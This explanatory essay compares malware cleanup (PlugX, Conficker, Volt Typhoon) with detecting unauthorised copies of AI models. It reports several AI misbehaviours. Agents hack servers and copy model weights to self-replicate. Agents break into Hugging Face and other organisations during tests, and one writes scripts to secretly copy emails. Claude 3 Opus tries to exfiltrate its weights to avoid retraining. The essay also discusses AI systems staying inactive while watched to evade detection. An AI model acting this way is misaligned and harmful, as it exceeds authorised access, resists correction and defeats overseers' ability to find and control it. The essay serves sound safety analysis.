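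In September 2023 Aimé and Meslay, two researchers at the French security company Sekoia, paid $7 to take over one of the worm's control addresses, which was no longer in use. In *Unplugging PlugX* (2024), they report that more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries contacted the control address in six months, but only 90,000 to 100,000 did so on any one day.

Those two figures are consistent with very different numbers of infected machines. If 95,000 machines called every day and each got a new address once a week, they would produce about 2.5 million addresses in six months. But 2.5 million machines with fixed addresses would give the same two counts if each called on only about seven days in that time. Aimé and Meslay describe the botnet as small, whereas Sekoia told The Hacker News (2024) that PlugX had affected several million victims. The daily count is safer for estimating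 a minimum, although some machines may share an address and others may change theirs during the day. It also covers only one of four known control addresses.

Anybody else who acquired the address could have sent commands to the infected computers, so the researchers looked for ways to remove the worm. They found two:

- PlugX already had a command that made it delete itself from a computer. The sinkhole could send this in a single reply, but it left any infected USB stick untouched.
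- The researchers could instead send a small cleaning program that removed the worm from the computer and from any stick plugged in at the time. This meant moving the owner's files and deleting data that the worm had collected on the stick.

Sekoia offered the tools to national authorities and let each country decide whether to use them. French authorities began their operation in July 2024, and within days it had removed the malware for about a hundred victims in six countries, according to SC Media's *Joint France, Europol operation seeks to purge PlugX malware infections*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected addresses but only ten carried out removals. Those ten mostly used the self-deletion command because it interfered less with people's computers.

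The campaign sent 59,475 cleaning messages to 5,539 addresses, an average of nearly 11 per address. Many machines may have shared an address, and some may have been infected again after cleaning, so neither number is a count of cleaned machines.

In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. It tested the command to delete PlugX, then used it to clean about 4,258 computers and networks. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) cites the FBI's figure of at least 45,000 US addresses that had contacted the control server since September 2023. These figures don't show what share of the infected machines the FBI cleaned, because one machine could have used many addresses over those 16 months.

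The FBI notified owners through their internet providers after removing the worm. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in a statement to TechTarget that such warrants let the government remove files from thousands of innocent people's computers without prior notice, and with only a rough idea of whether the computers are in the United States. But the Justice Department says that owners typically didn't know they were infected. The FBI would have had to find each of them before asking permission, and the experience with Conficker suggests that many would not have responded.

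Neither removal method could reach computers kept off the internet or USB sticks that weren't plugged in. A stick has no internet connection of its own, so it never contacts the sinkhole, and the more thorough program could clean it only if it was plugged into an infected computer that was online when the program ran. Vumetric's *French Authorities Launch Operation to Remove PlugX Malware from Infected Systems* (2024) repeats Sekoia's warning that the worm can remain on unconnected sticks for a long time.

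One of these sticks could infect a clean computer years later, and that computer would then infect other sticks. If the computer is online, a sinkhole can detect the new infection, but only if someone is still running the sinkhole and has authority to act. The last US warrant expired on 3 January 2025.

### Intruders who remain for months or years

"Dwell time" is the number of days an intruder spends in a network before being discovered. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 days a year earlier. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel, so intruders who are found are now usually found much sooner.

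The reported median time to detection leaves out every intrusion that nobody has found. Suppose investigators find 100 intrusions, half of them within 14 days, and another 50 are still undiscovered. The reported median is 14 days, but defenders found only a third of the 150 intrusions within that time. Better detection can raise the median at first, because investigators start finding intruders who have been there for years.

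A criminal who demands a ransom has to reveal the attack to get paid, while a spy benefits from staying hidden. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to a group of intruders who stayed much longer, often in network-edge devices, such as routers, that keep few security records. Endigest's summary gives 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities.

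In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners reported signs that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by China's government, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years (*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*).

Volt Typhoon relied on valid user accounts and on tools already present in the victims' systems. A search for known malware can therefore find nothing while the intruder still has access. Investigators have to look for unusual behaviour instead, such as an account that logs in at odd times or reads files its owner has no reason to open. If the intruder is inactive during the investigation, the evidence is in old records, if the organisation has kept them.

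### Removing malware without finding it

Several remedies work without anyone first identifying the infected machines, but each leaves something behind.

| Remedy | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Closes a weakness so malware can't use it to enter | Existing infections, and other routes such as USB sticks |
| Forced updates with a removal tool | Repairs and cleans machines whether or not anyone suspects them | Machines that are offline or don't accept updates, and stored copies elsewhere |
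| Taking over control servers | Stops the attacker from sending commands through them | Malware that still runs and may still spread |
| Sending a deletion command | Removes malware from machines that contact the server | Silent machines, unplugged drives and the original weakness |
| Restarting | Clears malware that exists only in memory | Malware saved to disk, and the original weakness |

Like vaccination, patching can end a worm's spread without reaching every machine, if enough machines have the patch and the worm has no other way in.

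Forced updates are closer to mass drug administration, since they treat every machine they reach without diagnosing it first. Microsoft includes a malware removal tool in Windows' automatic updates. It is easy to send most machines such a tool repeatedly, but, as with yaws, extra rounds achieve little if they always miss the same machines. Conficker turned off Windows updates on the machines it infected, which made them among the least likely to receive the tool.

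Some owners also turned updates off themselves. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often feared that an update would disable their software, although Microsoft said it provided security updates to them too. Asghari and colleagues found that countries with high rates of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable machine at the peak as countries with low rates, after adjusting for general technological development. This is only a correlation, but it supports their recommendation to install security updates by default, including on unlicensed copies.

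Taking over the control servers can protect millions of machines at once, but the defenders have to keep control. In late 2008 the security company FireEye registered the domains that the spam botnet Srizbi would contact next. FireEye ran short of money after about two weeks, and the attackers regained control. Police who dismantle control servers still have to deal with the infected machines. Tribunal de Paris' *Opération cyber internationale Endgame* (2024) reports that French investigators had coordinated the takedown of dozens of servers and would next have to alert thousands of victims.

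Replacing old computers eventually removes infections that every other remedy has missed. But Asghari and colleagues found that in many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it could infect. People with infected computers were apparently slower than average to replace them, and some of the remaining infections may have been in forgotten equipment that nobody thought of as a computer.

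## Finding copies of AI systems

An AI model can also end up on a computer where it isn't supposed to be, because a person stole it or an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) copied it there. The main thing to copy is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that lets the model run on suitable software and hardware. An agent also needs a harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. As with malware, a stored copy is an inactive file, and a running copy is one that a computer is executing.

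### Running copies and stored copies

The five questions from the opening section have different answers for the two.

| Question | Running copy | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Does it spread while hidden? | It can, if it can break into other machines | Only if somebody or something copies the file |
| Does it end in a visible sign? | Often, through busy chips, network traffic or damage | No |
| Is its duration bounded? | It lasts as long as its hardware, power and any rent | No |
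| Is there a test for it? | Monitoring of chips and networks | A file check, if somebody searches the disk |
| Can people treat it without a test? | Partly, by cutting off power or networks | Only by wiping disks that may hold nothing |

A large model runs on accelerators, chips built for the calculations such models require. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-122B, an openly released Chinese model, on two accelerators that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. A smaller Qwen model needed one older chip, at roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Cloud companies keep billing records, network operators log traffic, and data centres meter their electricity. Running a copy on a hijacked server avoids the rent, but the server's owner may notice that the chips are busy.

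A stored copy leaves hardly any such records once the transfer is over. Blood tests can detect latent yaws because the body makes antibodies against it, but a computer doesn't react to an inactive file, so a searcher has to examine the disk itself. The file can also last indefinitely, because anyone can copy it exactly onto a new disk before the old one fails. The weights could become unusable if nobody kept software that runs them, though a programmer could write new software.

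Finding a copy of an openly released model may not be evidence of a problem, because anyone may download the weights and many disks already hold them lawfully. Laboratories that test sewage for polio have a similar difficulty, because people given the oral vaccine can shed the vaccine virus. A company's private weights are easier to judge, since any copy outside its authorised systems is suspect.

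Models with open weights also have something like an animal reservoir, because deleting every unauthorised copy would leave the public one in place. In a minority of successful runs, the agents that Air and colleagues tested downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, instead of copying them from the machine they started on, though nobody had suggested this to them.

### The Palisade experiment

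Air and colleagues ran their experiment at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. An agent started on one machine with instructions to take over another, a server with one planted weakness. It had to find the weakness, obtain login details, copy a model and its harness across, and start the model. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model that ran the agent | Successful attempts, leaving out refusals |
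|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen's weights instead of their own, which are private, so their results don't measure self-replication. The percentages also leave out refused attempts. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 attempts and succeeded in only 7% of the total. But refusals offer limited protection with an open model, because people can remove its safety training.

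In a separate test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the team then ended the test.

This demonstrated that such a chain is possible, but most attempts fail. In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in 1,000 would succeed on all three targets.

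A real copy could try more than once, so its reproduction number, R, would be the number of suitable targets it attacked multiplied by its success rate. At a 33% success rate, R passes 1 when a copy attacks more than three targets, and at 6% it takes about 17. Time is unlikely to limit spread, since each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with powerful enough chips.

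Security experts doubt that the results would carry over to real companies. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expects even moderate monitoring to catch an agent that sends 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it takes over a machine. Copying Qwen3.5-122B, which is about 119 gigabytes, would take 16 minutes at the full speed of a fast office connection (one gigabit per second). An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers the threat probably less urgent than ransomware or stolen passwords.

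Air and colleagues concede that their servers had no web application firewalls or intrusion detection, that real web applications rarely expose login details the way theirs did, and that the prompt named the target. They also point out that the AI industry routinely moves large models, so a big transfer won't always look suspicious.

The objection applies mostly to the break-in, and it is weaker now than when the paper came out in May 2026, because agents at OpenAI broke into a real company two months later. But those agents did not install copies of themselves there, and the Palisade agents that did copy themselves faced easy targets. Even together, the two cases don't show that an agent can break into a well-defended company and install a copy of itself there.

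The experiment also doesn't show that an agent would copy itself without instructions. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although the success rate it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Those tests cover separate parts of the process, such as obtaining computing power. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that a model that fails at these parts probably can't replicate, but one that succeeds at all of them may still be unable to.

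### Compute tracking and sewage

Every running copy uses computing power, much as every person with an active poliovirus infection sheds virus. To track computing power, authorities could record who owns advanced chips, and data centres could look for work that no customer had ordered. Like sewage testing, this could find copies before anyone noticed harm.

This works best for the largest models, which run on equipment that few organisations own. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) quotes sceptics who argue that models are too big to move around efficiently and could not get enough computing power to operate independently.

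Zhou and Freeman (2026) challenge that view in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and tested small models on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A model with nine billion weights got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware. At two bytes per weight, a model that size takes up about 18 gigabytes, less than a fifth of the 100 gigabytes in O'Reilly's objection.

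Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models, starting with GLM-5.2, completed the whole process in a simplified test. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the simplifications included removing some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

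They also expect such copies to spread slowly, taking days to double in number. If the number doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month. Compute tracking in data centres would miss all of them, just as sewage sampling misses homes with septic tanks.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make" and saw some "vendor exaggeration" in the post. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making AI look powerful. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says it is reasonable to consider autonomous spread after the summer's incidents, but that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

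For now, the models small enough to run outside data centres are less capable. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for the copies that could do the most harm, though it will weaken if small models keep improving.

Even inside data centres, compute tracking would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100,000 servers run AI models lawfully and ten run unauthorised copies. A monitoring system that catches 90% of the unauthorised copies and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful servers would report nine real cases and 1,000 false ones. Investigators would need a second check, such as asking each operator which customer had ordered the work.

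Compute tracking can't find stored copies, because they use no computing power. Investigators could use it to find active copies, but they would still have to search disks for the rest.

### One fingerprint for every copy

Unlike doctors looking for infections, investigators searching a disk can recognise every exact copy of stolen weights if they know the weights' hash, a short code that a program can calculate from any file. Identical files always give the same hash, and different files almost never do.

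Changing a single number in a model's weights changes the file's hash, so a search for the original hash would miss the altered copy. People often alter models for ordinary reasons, such as training them further. A program could compare the weights directly to look for near matches, but it might still miss heavily altered copies.

Recognition is therefore correlated across copies. In the opening section's calculation, by contrast, a campaign found each of 1,000 cases independently with probability 0.99, so it had only a 0.004% chance of finding them all. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 identical copies, and that investigators can search every disk and have a 99% chance of having the right hash. They then have a 99% chance of finding every copy and a 1% chance of finding none. They still miss ten copies on average, but only because of the 1% chance of missing all 1,000.

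Correlation helps only with recognising a file, and somebody still has to search the disk it is on. If r is the chance that the test recognises the file and d is the chance that the search reaches any one copy, independently of the others, the chance of finding all n copies is

r × d^n.

With r = 0.99, d = 0.999 and 1,000 copies, this is about 36%. With d = 0.99, it falls back to 0.004%. A perfect fingerprint therefore can't make up for unsearched disks, and nobody has the legal authority or practical means to search every disk in the world.

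If somebody alters a copy and it then spreads, its descendants inherit the alteration, so investigators who find one can use its hash to search for the rest. But exact copies don't build up mutations as poliovirus does, so investigators can't tell from the copy itself how old it is or which machine it came from. They have to rely on dates and logs, which may be missing or wrong.

### How long the 2026 incidents took to discover

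Several incidents in 2026 show how quickly companies notice when their own agents act without authority. Companies sometimes disclosed an incident well after discovering it, so the table lists the discovery and disclosure dates separately.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | Delay | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 6 to 8 days | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
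| Claude models break into three organisations | April or later | In a later review | Under four months | 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy emails secretly | Autumn | By 18 November | A few weeks at most | 18 November |

During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* gives the dates of the attack and of OpenAI's first suspicions.

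Người Đô Thị's *Rogue AI 2026* (2026), a Vietnamese adaptation of a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI received a safety alert on 27 June, 14 days before the attack began. The alert flagged a message board that the agents were sharing and their route into OpenAI's internal network, but OpenAI did not contain the problem and let the tests continue. At the peak, from 8 to 13 July, more than 1,000 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

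Anthropic took longer to notice its models' break-ins. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* reports that the company discovered the three break-ins only when it analysed its own tests. It blamed a misunderstanding with the firm that ran them. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, so the earliest break-in may have gone unnoticed for up to four months.

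The email scripts did no damage because the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

The three delays probably understate the problem because, like reported dwell times, they leave out anything that nobody has discovered. They also come from companies that had full records of what their agents had done, whereas the owner of a hijacked server would have much less information.

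All three cases were unauthorised actions by agents, and none is known to have left a copy of a model running outside its company's control. Sourbut (2026) makes this distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. He counts breaking into other systems and breaking out of a test environment as things that have happened, and full escape as hypothetical. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the July incident more dramatically, saying that the agents took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing. Even that is different from a copy surviving elsewhere.

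News coverage up to early December 2026 doesn't appear to include a confirmed surviving copy, but this is only weak evidence that there are none. Suppose someone is initially 98% sure that no such copy exists, and thinks any copy would have had a 90% chance of going unreported. By the Bayesian formula used for polio, the lack of reports raises that confidence only to 98.2%. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that companies have tightened security since the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do.

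### Systems that could wait

The calculations for polio and vivax rely on the pathogen behaving the same way whether or not anyone is looking for it, but a sufficiently capable AI system might choose when to act.

In the Bayesian formula, waiting makes officials more confident because s(t), the probability that a surviving infection stays undetected for t months, falls over time. If an AI system could tell when people were watching and did nothing noticeable during that time, s(t) would stay at 1. The formula then reduces to

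p / (p + (1 − p) × 1) = p,

so confidence that the system is gone would never rise above its starting value, however long the watch lasted.

Only a running copy could decide to stay inactive, because a stored copy makes no decisions and starts only when a person or another program starts it. An inactive running copy would still occupy memory, and the machine's owner might inspect or replace the machine, so waiting would carry some risk, which human intruders such as Volt Typhoon already accept.

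There is little evidence that current AI systems would wait like this. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Air and colleagues suggest that today's systems may have no lasting motive to replicate, but expect one to become more likely as companies train agents to pursue long-term goals.

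### Stopping copies without finding them

Futurism quotes Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warning that a rogue AI may soon be impossible to shut down because it could spread to thousands of machines worldwide. Each copy would work without the others, so switching one off would not affect the rest. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, also worries about a system with no central service to shut down.

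Ladish's warning assumes that the system can find thousands of suitable machines and keep them, which no experiment has shown. But if it could, people might turn to measures that don't require finding each copy. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three such measures against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide and threatens imminent catastrophe. He chose options that one actor could, in principle, carry out alone and quickly.

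- A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. It could stop running copies by destroying the equipment they depend on, but hospitals and water systems depend on similar equipment. It might also spare a disconnected disk.
- A global internet shutdown would stop copies from spreading or communicating over the internet. Those already running on local hardware could continue, and stored copies would be unaffected.
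- A specialised AI system could be built to counter the rogue one. If it worked by searching for copies and disabling them, it would miss machines that are offline, as the PlugX deletion command did, and people would have to trust it on everybody's computers.

These measures resemble mass drug administration, but azithromycin is safe for nearly everyone, while the first two options would certainly harm people who had no copy on their machines. Officials might also have to choose between them before they understood what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated committee of senior US security officials had to diagnose a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and recommend a response.

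A less drastic approach is to reduce R before anything escapes. Suppose a copy could find ten suitable servers and take over a third of them, making R about 3.3. If owners secured just over 70% of such servers, R would fall below 1 and the chains would tend to die out, even if nobody found every copy. Anthropic recommends strengthening systems in this way. However, a model that discovered new weaknesses could push R back up. Owners would also have to maintain their defences indefinitely, because somebody could start a stored copy years later.
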